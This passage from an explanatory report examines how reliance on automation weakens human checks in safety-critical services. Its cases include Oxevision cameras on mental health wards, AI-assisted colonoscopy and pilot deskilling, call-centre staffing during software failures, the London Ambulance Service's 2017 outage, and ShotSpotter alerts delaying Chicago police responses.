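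The system did raise an alert, so this was not an omission error like those in the flight simulators. Hourly visits alone could have left her unseen for nearly as long, so the camera could have brought help sooner if staff had responded. Part of the explanation is probably alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alerts because most are harmless. If each of 16 patients spends more than three minutes in the bathroom four times a day, staff get 64 alerts a day, almost all for showers and other ordinary visits. Staff soon get into the habit of resetting them from the office. But fatigue does not explain falsified records, which point to wider failures on the ward.

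Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in April 2021 after staff left her alone for 28 minutes when she should have had one-to-one care. They had muted the alerts. The BBC's *Trust admits 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that Zephan Trent, an executive at the Essex trust, told the inquiry that the mechanisms meant to make staff follow policy "clearly did not prevent these tragic events". The inquest into Michael Nolan's death, two days before Hart's, heard that staff had used Oxevision in place of physical observations. The jury also found their training on the system inadequate.

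A missed check on a ward with cameras is not always evidence that the cameras caused it. In *Henok Gebrsslasie*, a coroner's report from March 2025, Henry describes a 23-year-old patient in Coventry whom staff should have checked every 15 minutes. They found him dead nearly three hours after the last check, having missed about eleven. The ward was taking part in research on Oxevision, and the camera had recorded his final contact with staff. But the coroner's stated concern was that the trust still had not fitted alarms to bedroom doors, not that staff had trusted the camera. Poor observation was also a problem long before the technology reached mental health services about ten years ago.

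The cameras may also harm some patients. Sophie Alderman, who died in August 2022, believed the government had hacked the camera in her room. Her mother told the inquiry that the monitoring had made Sophie's paranoia worse. Her mother also fears that families will wonder whether a relative died "believing help was coming" after an alert that nobody answered, as Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports.

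### The maker's reply and the evidence for the cameras

The company argues that the cameras save lives. Laura Cozens, its head of patient safety, told the inquiry that Oxevision had helped staff respond to possible serious harm in 1,774 incidents. She also said it prevented falls on a dementia ward and freed staff from paperwork. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Oxevision had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 other self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards alone.

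If even a small share of those patients would have died without an alert, the system has prevented more deaths than its critics blame on it. But the totals do not show how many of the patients staff would have found anyway, or how many incidents the camera missed. They also leave out any patient whose decline a nurse would have noticed in conversation if she were still visiting. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) reports that five monitored patients at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, but that number does not show how many would have died on a ward without cameras.

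Lionel Tarassenko, who founded the company, told Democracy for Sale there was "no evidence that the appropriate use" of Oxevision had contributed to any inpatient's death. He also pointed to research showing less self-harm and better sleep. His claim about deaths may be true, but the critics' argument is mostly about inappropriate use. If a camera makes staff more likely to skip visits, the skipped visits are part of its effect on safety, even when policy forbids them.

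Independent reviewers found that research weak. A review commissioned by NHS England, which oversees the health service, covered nine studies of Oxevision and found insufficient evidence that such surveillance was improving safety or reducing costs. Eight of the nine studies reported conflicts of interest connected to the company. The public inquiry then gave two statisticians, Christodoulou and Donnelly, 50 papers to appraise, according to the hearing transcript from the Lampard Inquiry (2026). They concluded that the evidence offers "only limited and cautious support" for such cameras, as Edwards reports in *Mental health services in Essex*. The weak evidence of benefit makes any loss of visits harder to justify, although it does not show that the cameras cause harm.

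### What NHS guidance requires

Regulators have told staff and trusts not to substitute monitoring systems for in-person care. CQC's *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* states that trusts should not use such systems to reduce staff numbers, and that staff should be able to show they are meeting patients' needs in person. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025) asks clinicians to consider whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive option. The principles also require consent, and the company says Oxevision complies with them. NSUN, a network of mental health service users, objects that the principles do not oblige trusts to act. *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Oxevision, reports that NHS England did refer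 ten trusts to the CQC after the group had carried out its own review.

Individual trusts have similar rules but have made different decisions about where to use Oxevision. North East London's first procedure described it as a "safety net" between required observations and not a replacement for them. In July 2025 an internal review found significant safety concerns and too little evidence that the system worked as intended. The trust has since stopped using it on most wards, though it remains on by default in seclusion rooms and in rooms where people wait for assessment after the police bring them in. East London uses it only in seclusion rooms, and lists an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation" among the risks. Oxford Health has extended it to 25 of its 26 mental health wards, where staff turn the camera on only if the patient consents, with exceptions for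 some patients who lack the capacity to decide.

The Essex trust moved to a similar opt-in arrangement in 2026, according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). Consent addresses the privacy problem but does little to reduce complacency. It could also create a risk on wards where only some cameras are on, because a nurse may forget which patients nobody is monitoring.

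On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). A suspension would restore the visits only if wards had enough staff to make them. Otherwise, patients could lose the alerts without getting the visits back.

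### When checking less is reasonable

Staff who check less are not always complacent. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misread the causes of errors people make with automated systems and choose remedies that don't work. When a good monitor's alarm stays silent, that is evidence that the patient is safe, and a nurse who ignored it would waste time that someone else needs. If *p* is the chance that a visit finds a patient in danger whom the monitor missed, *B* is the harm the visit would prevent and *C* is the burden of the visit, including staff time and lost sleep, the visit is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than *C*. Better monitoring lowers *p*, so fewer visits are worthwhile.

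The time saved could also outweigh the extra misses. In the earlier example, two more emergencies were missed after staff began to check less. If staff used the spare hours to prevent three deaths elsewhere, patients as a whole were safer, and a hospital that insisted on the old number of checks would be doing harm.

This argument needs a good estimate of *p*, which staff are badly placed to make. Suppose one visit in 100,000 finds a patient in danger whom the camera missed. A nurse who makes 200 visits a shift would work 500 shifts on average, or more than two years, before finding one. From her own experience, the visits would seem pointless. Yet the invented ward makes about 560,000 visits a year, which would find five or six such patients and take about 9,300 hours, or between five and six full-time jobs. Managers should decide openly, using data from many wards, whether one job for each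 patient found is worth paying for, rather than leave that decision to a tired nurse on a night shift.

Failures are also unevenly distributed. A camera that works well on sleeping patients may do badly in a bathroom, so an average failure rate that justifies fewer visits overall could greatly understate failures for some patients. Nor does a rational decision to save effort easily explain the 1993 experiment. Even at its most reliable, the software failed to correct one in eight malfunctions, which is not rare, yet volunteers whose software had constant reliability still missed two-thirds of the failures.

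For some jobs, a human check may not be worth keeping. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes that full automation often suits rigid tasks in which failures are unlikely. That description fits playing a recorded message about a power cut, but not judging whether a distressed person is safe.

### Remedies for under-checking

Training is the usual response after an accident, but the evidence for it is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had taken an AI course, and Parasuraman and Manzey are pessimistic about instructions in their review. Training seems to work better when it includes actual failures. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more afterwards than people who had only heard that it might, though they still did not check everything. Nolan's inquest shows that basic training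 matters too, since staff can't compensate for weaknesses in a system that nobody has explained to them.

Telling people that they are responsible has less effect than one might expect. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Punishing a nurse for a missed check may therefore do little to protect the next patient if her colleagues have the same workload and alerts.

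Seeded failures are test cases that managers slip into normal work to see whether staff catch them. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. The tests keep staff alert by making failures less rare, and they measure how many failures staff catch. If reviewers of chatbot conversations caught 40 of 50 seeded emergencies, their true catch rate would probably be between 66 and 90%. This would provide an estimate of *c* in the example, which hospitals and chatbot companies otherwise have to guess. Seeding is harder on a ward because a patient in danger is hard to fake and each test takes a nurse away from real patients. A hospital could instead run a few test alerts and time how quickly staff reach the room.

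Showing a system's uncertainty helps staff decide what to check only if the system reports low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The chatbots that under-rated psychiatric emergencies in Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests expressed high confidence every time, so displaying it would have reassured staff about the wrong ratings. A simpler signal that a system is not working would still help. Robinette's team concluded that robots guiding people in danger must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". A bedroom monitor could show in large letters that it is off, muted or unable to find a pulse, instead of leaving the screen blank.

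Required independent checks address the problem most directly, because they do not depend on whether staff trust the system. If staff in the example kept catching 80% of the improved system's misses, only four emergencies would go undetected. To keep the check independent, a reviewer should judge a conversation before seeing the detector's score, and a nurse should look at the patient before looking at the tablet. Staff also need time reserved for the check, since people in the 1993 experiment monitored well when they had nothing else to do.

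A written requirement is not enough. In Hart's case, CCTV footage revealed that staff had falsified observation records. Hospitals could routinely check a random sample of recorded visits against such footage, before anyone dies. Corridor cameras would show whether a nurse went to the door, without filming patients in their bedrooms.

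## How the human channel weakens when it is used less

A nurse who has stopped checking patients who are on a monitor can start again tomorrow, as long as she still knows how and the ward still has enough nurses. Over months or years, automation can erode both skill and staffing. People get worse at a job they seldom do by hand. Managers who see fewer calls budget for fewer call-takers. Paper forms, spare phone lines and backup computers go unused, and nobody notices when they stop working. These losses do little harm while the software runs well, but they become dangerous when it fails and everyone needs the human channel at once.

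### Skills that fade without practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than normal operation because the process is already abnormal and needs unusual actions. So the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. After a long period of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

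Bainbridge also noted that people learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and remember little of what they learn only in a classroom. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills they gained when they ran it by hand, but their successors never ran it that way. The decline in skill may therefore not show until the first operators retire.

Operators also need to know the current situation when they take over. Bainbridge described manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A call-taker who suddenly has to take over a voice agent's calls in the middle of a storm has no time to prepare this way, and may not know which roads are blocked or which reports are duplicates.

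The argument applies only partly to emergency call-taking. If software handles minor calls, such as complaints about barking dogs, new recruits have fewer easy calls to practice calming a caller or getting an address. But they may also spend more time on emergencies and get better at handling them. Bainbridge did not measure how quickly any skill fades. The best measurements come from medicine and aviation.

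### The colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors did without this help once they had become used to it.

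Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

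This evidence is about skill in planned patient examinations, not emergencies. The AI was off because the schedule required it, and nobody had to take over from a failing system.

The Polish colonoscopy study is weaker evidence about skill than its headline figures suggest, because it compares two periods and has no group of doctors who went without AI throughout. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The detection rate may have fallen because the doctors worked faster, or because the new patients had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed.

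The results with AI support this doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Earlier trials had led people to expect AI to raise detection by about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to AI and did worse without it. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

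Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, in a published reply that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), argued that doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool takes over one. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. The Polish team responded that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

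Two other studies found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
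|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times those before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so a fall that large is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its rooms, and found no decline in the rooms without it. Doctors could have improved with experience over those three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

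The studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the decline is more like a habit of relying on the tool than a lost ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Even a habit that wears off in weeks would be a problem in an emergency centre, where staff may have to take over within a minute.

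### What pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, although only two of them practised flying without any of these aids. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the navigation computer, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, three descended below the minimum permitted altitude, and only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

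The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until they got a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, so it can't show how much of this was due to automation. But the pattern fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their physical skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. Emergency call-taking depends far more on recall and recognition than on physical skill. A call-taker who is out of practice may forget which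 question comes next, or fail to suspect a stroke when someone calls to ask about clinic hours.

Physical skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This result probably differs from the 747 result because the 747 study counted only large errors, such as being 300 feet off the assigned altitude, whereas a landing approach reveals small ones.

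People may not notice that their skills have declined. Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for a US airline pilot's licence. Managers therefore cannot rely on call-takers' own judgement of whether they are ready to work without the software.

### When staffing follows the number of calls

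A human channel can also weaken because it has fewer people, even if they all stay skilled. If a centre gets 120 four-minute calls an hour, they add up to 480 minutes of work, enough to keep eight people constantly busy. Because calls arrive at random, the centre needs more than eight people to avoid long queues.

Planners usually work out how many with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait. If *a* is the workload (eight here) and *N* is the number of call-takers, then

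chance of waiting = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where *X* = (*a*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ / *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate and that nobody hangs up. It works only when *N* is greater than *a*, since otherwise the queue keeps growing.

With 11 call-takers, a caller's chance of waiting is about 0.25 and the average wait is about 20 seconds. Software then takes half the calls, and the centre lets its staff fall to six. The chance of waiting rises to about 0.28 and the average wait to about 34 seconds. The service looks almost as good to the managers as before, with little more than half the staff.

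Then the software fails and all 120 calls an hour go to six people, who can answer only 90. The queue grows by 30 an hour. After one hour, a new caller joins behind 30 others and waits 20 minutes, and after two hours the wait is 40 minutes. If the software then comes back and takes half of the new calls, the six need another two hours to clear the backlog. If the centre had kept its original 11 call-takers, callers would have waited no longer during the failure than they did before the software arrived.

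A centre that answers 911 calls first would protect most people in obvious danger, but non-emergency callers would do nearly all the waiting. Those callers could include someone reporting a stroke without recognising it.

A centre can lose staff without dismissing anyone. Many US centres have vacancies they can't fill, and a centre whose software keeps queues short has less reason to keep recruiting. As people leave, its staff can fall from 11 to six over several years.

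### The night London went back to paper

The London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system, which tracks emergency calls and helps staff allocate ambulances, failed at about half past midnight on 1 January 2017, the service's busiest time of the year. Staff had to return to manual working, and call-takers used paper forms and a card index with the same triage questions.

Staff had regular training on the paper system, and the service had brought in extra clinicians for the night, but paper was much slower and could not keep up with the calls. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) explains that the service normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day. Neighbouring ambulance services had their own New Year rush and could offer little help, so the phone system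 began to redirect calls to other emergency services, which answered 494 of them.

Some patients waited up to seven hours for an ambulance, and one call went unanswered for nearly 25 minutes, according to BBC News' *IT fault led to new year London ambulance delays, report finds*. The ambulance service says the long delays affected patients whose conditions were not life-threatening, with one possible exception. A patient who was conscious and breathing got the second-highest priority, but no ambulance was free. The call-taker stayed on the line, learned that the patient had suddenly got worse, and raised the priority. An ambulance arrived within 12 minutes, but the patient had died.

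Westminster Extra's *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve* covers the inquest into what appears to be the same death, that of 53-year-old Victor Bede. A manager from the service told the inquest that the number of calls and the computer failure had both contributed to the delay. The crash had also made it harder to see where ambulances were. Some delay was likely that night even with working computers, so it is uncertain how much the failure added and whether an earlier ambulance would have saved him.

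The dispatch system was available again within 90 minutes. Staff then had to copy the paper records into it while calls kept coming, and it took another four hours to restore normal operations.

The service used the same paper system again on 26 April 2017, this time for planned maintenance on a quiet night. An upgrade went wrong, so staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. They answered calls and sent ambulances with no measurable delay. A manual procedure that passes a test on a quiet night can therefore still fail at the busiest time of the year.

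The London failure did not follow a cut in staff, and no AI had taken over any calls. A centre that had let staff numbers fall as software took over more of the work would have coped less well that night.

### Why failures and surges coincide

If system failures were independent of surges in calls, the two would rarely coincide. A centre with a surge in 1% of hours and a failure in 0.1% would have both at once for about one hour every 11 years. But if the system were down for 2% of surge hours, the overlap would be nearly two hours a year. There are several reasons to expect failures to be more common during surges.

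Heavy use can itself cause the failure. In London, an upgrade had stopped the database from properly emptying its store of deleted records. The fault did little harm on ordinary days, but on New Year's Day, 18 months after the upgrade, managing that store used up all the system's resources just as a large number of calls came in.

A single event can also create patients and disable equipment, as when a storm injures people and brings down power lines, or a heatwave makes people ill and overheats computers. On 19 July 2022, when London reached 40°C, the hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' lost both of its main data centres (Guy's and St Thomas', 2023). Each was supposed to back up the other, but both were exposed to the same heat and had inadequate cooling. The failure took down most of the clinical computer systems at three hospitals, and staff went back to paper. Over the next two weeks,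 the trust carried out 68% of its usual number of diagnostic tests and 71% of its planned surgical admissions. Patient Safety Learning reports 20 cases of low harm and one of moderate harm, in which a patient missed a pancreas transplant because staff could not monitor them safely. That patient later had a successful operation.

A failure can also increase demand, because people who can't get through call again and people whose ambulance is late call to ask where it is. If many centres use the same company's voice agent, one fault could hit all of them at once, and none would have spare staff to take its neighbours' calls.

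### Protecting the fallback

The most direct protection is to set a minimum number of call-takers, based on how many calls would arrive if the software stopped. This table continues the invented example. Its last column assumes that the dispatch system has also failed and that working on paper lengthens each call from four minutes to six.

| Call-takers on duty | Chance of waiting while the software works | If the software fails | If staff must also use paper |
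|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | Queue grows by 30 an hour | Queue grows by 60 an hour |
| 9 | 2% | 65% wait; average wait 2.6 minutes | Queue grows by 30 an hour |
| 11 | 0.3% | About 25% wait; average wait 20 seconds | Queue grows by 10 an hour |

A centre needs at least nine staff to keep up when only the voice agent fails. Even the original 11 would slowly fall behind if they had to work on paper, so the centre also needs a partner to take its overflow calls. London's experience suggests choosing a partner far enough away that its weather and busy nights are different.

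Regular manual drills help maintain the skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it. An emergency centre could switch off its voice agent for an hour on a quiet morning, and compare how often its call-takers recognised cardiac arrests before and after it introduced the agent.

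After the 2017 failure, technical investigators proposed that the London Ambulance Service schedule maintenance so that each of its five shifts works through a maintenance period every two years. Staff work on paper during these periods, which gives them practice. If call-takers forget procedures as fast as the pilots who stopped flying for four months, two years is too long to go without practice. Centres could run short exercises away from the live phones between maintenance periods.

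The exercises should vary. In the 747 study, pilots whose airlines had them practise responding to puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar failures. Some drills should also use recorded calls at New Year's volume, because a drill on a quiet night will not show where the procedure fails.

The fallback also needs separate infrastructure. A backup in another building is of limited use if it depends on the same power supply, network or cooling design. At Guy's and St Thomas', the failure took down the intranet that managers would have used to tell staff what was happening. A call centre needs a way to send calls to people without going through the voice agent, and printed instructions for doing so.

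Finally, a centre should test the whole switch to manual work and back. It should time how long staff take to notice the failure, redirect calls, bring in extra people and later enter the paper records. London's reviewers recommended giving each paper form a unique number that also appears in the call log, so that staff don't later match a call to the wrong record. The Guy's and St Thomas' review recommended periodic, thorough tests of recovery after the trust took weeks to restore systems that only a few people fully understood.

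### The cost of keeping people ready

The obvious objection is that these measures spend the money automation was supposed to save. In the example, keeping nine call-takers on duty instead of six, day and night, would take about 15 more employees. At the average US dispatcher's pay of about $56,000, they would cost more than $800,000 a year. If the software fails for ten hours a year, the centre pays over $80,000 for each hour of failure the extra staff cover, and the same money might save more lives if spent on an extra ambulance.

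The three extra people are also useful when nothing has failed, which weakens this objection. They reduce the chance of waiting on an ordinary day from 28% to 2%, and in quieter moments they can check a sample of the calls that the software handled, or run the drills. The centre still needs two fewer people on duty than before, which saves more than $500,000 a year in pay, not counting the cost of the software.

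Some of the reserve can also be on call at home. If three people can log in within 15 minutes of a failure, the queue grows by only seven or eight calls before they start, and all nine can then clear it in about half an hour. This is much cheaper than keeping them in the building, but it won't work if the same failure cuts off their connection.

Drills on live calls give staff practice but may slow the service. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), addresses a similar conflict. It encourages airlines to let pilots practice flying by hand, on real flights when feasible, but asks them to consider workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience when deciding when to do so. It does not ask pilots to give up automation, which it says has substantially improved flight safety.

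Bainbridge anticipated the temptation to economise on training once a system works well, and argued that the most successful systems may need "the greatest investment in human operator training". These systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators get the least practice on the job. Staff at a centre whose voice agent fails every week don't need many drills, because the failures already give them practice.

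Some centres cannot afford or recruit nine call-takers and may have to choose between six with software and six without it. The software is then clearly worth having, but these centres need another plan for when it fails. A recorded message could ask non-urgent callers to try again the next day. If it turned away 40 of the 60 non-emergency calls an hour, six call-takers could keep up with the rest. The message would also turn away some people who had mistaken an emergency for something that could wait.

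## Automated alerts that take responders away from emergency calls

Even without losing staff, an emergency service can reach people late if its responders are busy with automated alerts. While officers search an empty street because a sensor reported a shooting, a woman a mile away may have to wait longer for them as her former partner breaks down her door.

The best-studied example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system used in about 170 cities. Its maker, SoundThinking, puts microphones on buildings and streetlights. Software identifies sounds that resemble gunshots and locates their source by comparing when they reached each microphone. A human reviewer listens to the recording and sends the location to the police, usually within a minute of the shot.

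Chicago installed the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, and switched it off in September 2024. The city gave every alert the same priority as a 911 call about an immediate threat to life. Officers had to search within 25 metres of the reported spot for victims, witnesses and evidence, and each search took about 20 minutes. With roughly 70 alerts a day and about three officers at each, the searches took up some 75 hours of police time a day.

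The city's inspector general estimated that only about 9% of alerts in 2020 and early 2021 led to evidence of a gun crime, according to *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, VerBruggen's 2025 review for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Many of the other alerts may still have been real gunfire, because revolvers leave no casings on the ground and some shooters pick theirs up, but officers spend the same time searching whether or not the gunfire was real.

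### What happened to other 911 calls

Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, measured how the sensors affected 911 callers in Chicago. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much two groups change. For example, the average time for police to arrive might rise from 13 to 16 minutes in districts that get sensors, and from 13 to 14 in districts that don't. Something that affected the whole city, such as a shortage of officers, probably added one minute everywhere, so the estimated effect of the sensors would be the other two minutes.

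The method assumes that, without the sensors, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand, and Topper and Ferrazares saw little sign of a difference in the year before installation. Because Chicago's districts got their sensors at different times, they could compare each district that had sensors with districts still waiting for them and with districts that never got any.

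The journal version, published online in July 2026, covers calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer (23% in earlier drafts), officers took 13% longer to arrive, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The remaining details come from the August 2024 draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024), which covered the most urgent class of 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. Dispatch took about five minutes on average and arrival about 13, so dispatch was delayed by about one minute and arrival by nearly two. About 3% of these calls ended in an arrest, so a 9% drop means roughly one fewer arrest for every 370 calls.

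The delays were longer when officers were scarce. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, dispatch slowed by 27% and arrival by 17%, compared with 14% and 8% on better-staffed days. Between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m., when there were few alerts, officers arrived about as quickly as before. Both patterns are what we would expect if the alerts were using up officers' time.

Police also arrived later, by about 69 seconds, at calls for emergency medical services. Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to wait for the police if a scene might be dangerous, so someone stabbed in a fight could have waited longer for treatment. The economists did not measure whether anyone died because of the delay.

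The arrival figures are less reliable than the dispatch figures, because no dispatch times were missing but in about 45% of cases officers had not recorded when they arrived. Chicago has been slow to fix this. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up to OIG’s Evaluation of Chicago Police Department 911 Response Time Data* (2026) found that the police had still not carried out two of five corrective actions.

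A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the districts that never got sensors. When Topper and Ferrazares left these out, the estimated delays were still positive but no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to losing about half their data. But the city put sensors where there was most gun violence, so the main comparison is between more and less violent districts, where response times might have diverged even without the sensors. The results held when they excluded 2020, a year when violence rose sharply, and when they accounted for other police technology introduced at around the same time.

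### What happened when Chicago switched the sensors off

If the alerts slowed the police down, response times should have improved when the alerts were switched off. In May 2026 Robert Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published an analysis of the shutdown, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026) reported that police reached the most serious calls four minutes faster. *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that this was roughly twice the improvement in areas without sensors. Since response times in those areas also improved by about two minutes, only about two of the four minutes could be due to the shutdown.

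| Periods compared | Improvement where sensors had been | Improvement elsewhere | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and six months after the shutdown | 4.2 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.4 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Critics objected most strongly to the comparison of different seasons. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) points out that the first comparison sets a spring and summer with sensors against an autumn and winter without them. Chicago gets fewer urgent calls in cold weather, and the drop probably matters most in high-crime areas. This is a good objection to the four-minute headline figure and, to some extent, to the two-minute difference, but it doesn't apply to the second comparison, which uses the same months in both years. Ralph Clark, SoundThinking's chief executive,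 argued in the company's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a year-on-year comparison would show almost no effect, but the second comparison shows a difference of 1.3 minutes.

SoundThinking also used the project's own data to calculate, month by month, how much slower the police were in areas with sensors than elsewhere. They were 1.3 to 1.8 minutes slower from April to June 2024, but no slower in July and August, while the sensors were still on. They became more than two minutes faster only in December, three months after the shutdown. The company attributes this to the seasons, but the monthly figures don't fit either that explanation or an effect of the sensors well. Summer crime should have kept the gap wide in July and August, while an effect of the sensors should have lasted until September and then ended.

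SoundThinking also objects that Vargas left out calls about gunshots, the emergencies the system is meant for. He excluded them because police records did not always distinguish the system's alerts from 911 calls. Calls unrelated to gunfire are the right ones for studying whether other people waited longer, but they can't show whether the system was worth having, because they leave out everyone it was meant to help.

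The company has a stronger argument when it says that the South and West Sides differ from the quieter areas Vargas compared them with. Homicides fell by about a third in the areas that had lost their sensors, in line with a large national decline. Less violence there would have freed officers with or without ShotSpotter. Vargas told aldermen, "I'm not telling you that turning ShotSpotter off produced these numbers," according to WBBM Newsradio's *ShotSpotter study author breaks down data for City Council*. He had promised a causal analysis for August 2026, as Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) reports.

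The shutdown analysis is weak evidence on its own but more persuasive alongside the installation study, because their results agree. Police took nearly two minutes longer to arrive after the sensors were installed. After the sensors were switched off, response times improved by one to two minutes more than elsewhere. The best available estimate is a delay of about one to two minutes, though both studies compare violent areas with calmer ones and could share the same error.

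### Whether so few alerts could cause such a delay

City Journal gives another reason for doubt. Chicago's police get 30,000 to 50,000 top-priority calls a month, but in 2024 only 2,000 to 3,000 alerts a month came without a 911 call about the same noise. VerBruggen calculates that 75 hours a day, spread over the whole force, is about 12 minutes per officer per month.

Averages like these understate the effect on waiting times. Many officers are not on patrol at any given moment, and dispatchers rarely send a car from another district. When nearly all the local cars are busy, a little extra work can lengthen the queue a lot. The formula for call-takers in the previous section applies to police cars as well. Suppose a district has ten cars and each job takes one car 30 minutes:

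| Share of time each car is busy | Average wait for a free car | Average wait with 5% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 80% | 6.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

The same extra work adds five seconds in the first case and more than three minutes in the second. A few alerts could therefore plausibly cause a one-minute delay in a stretched district. This is also consistent with Topper and Ferrazares's finding that delays were longer when fewer officers were on duty.

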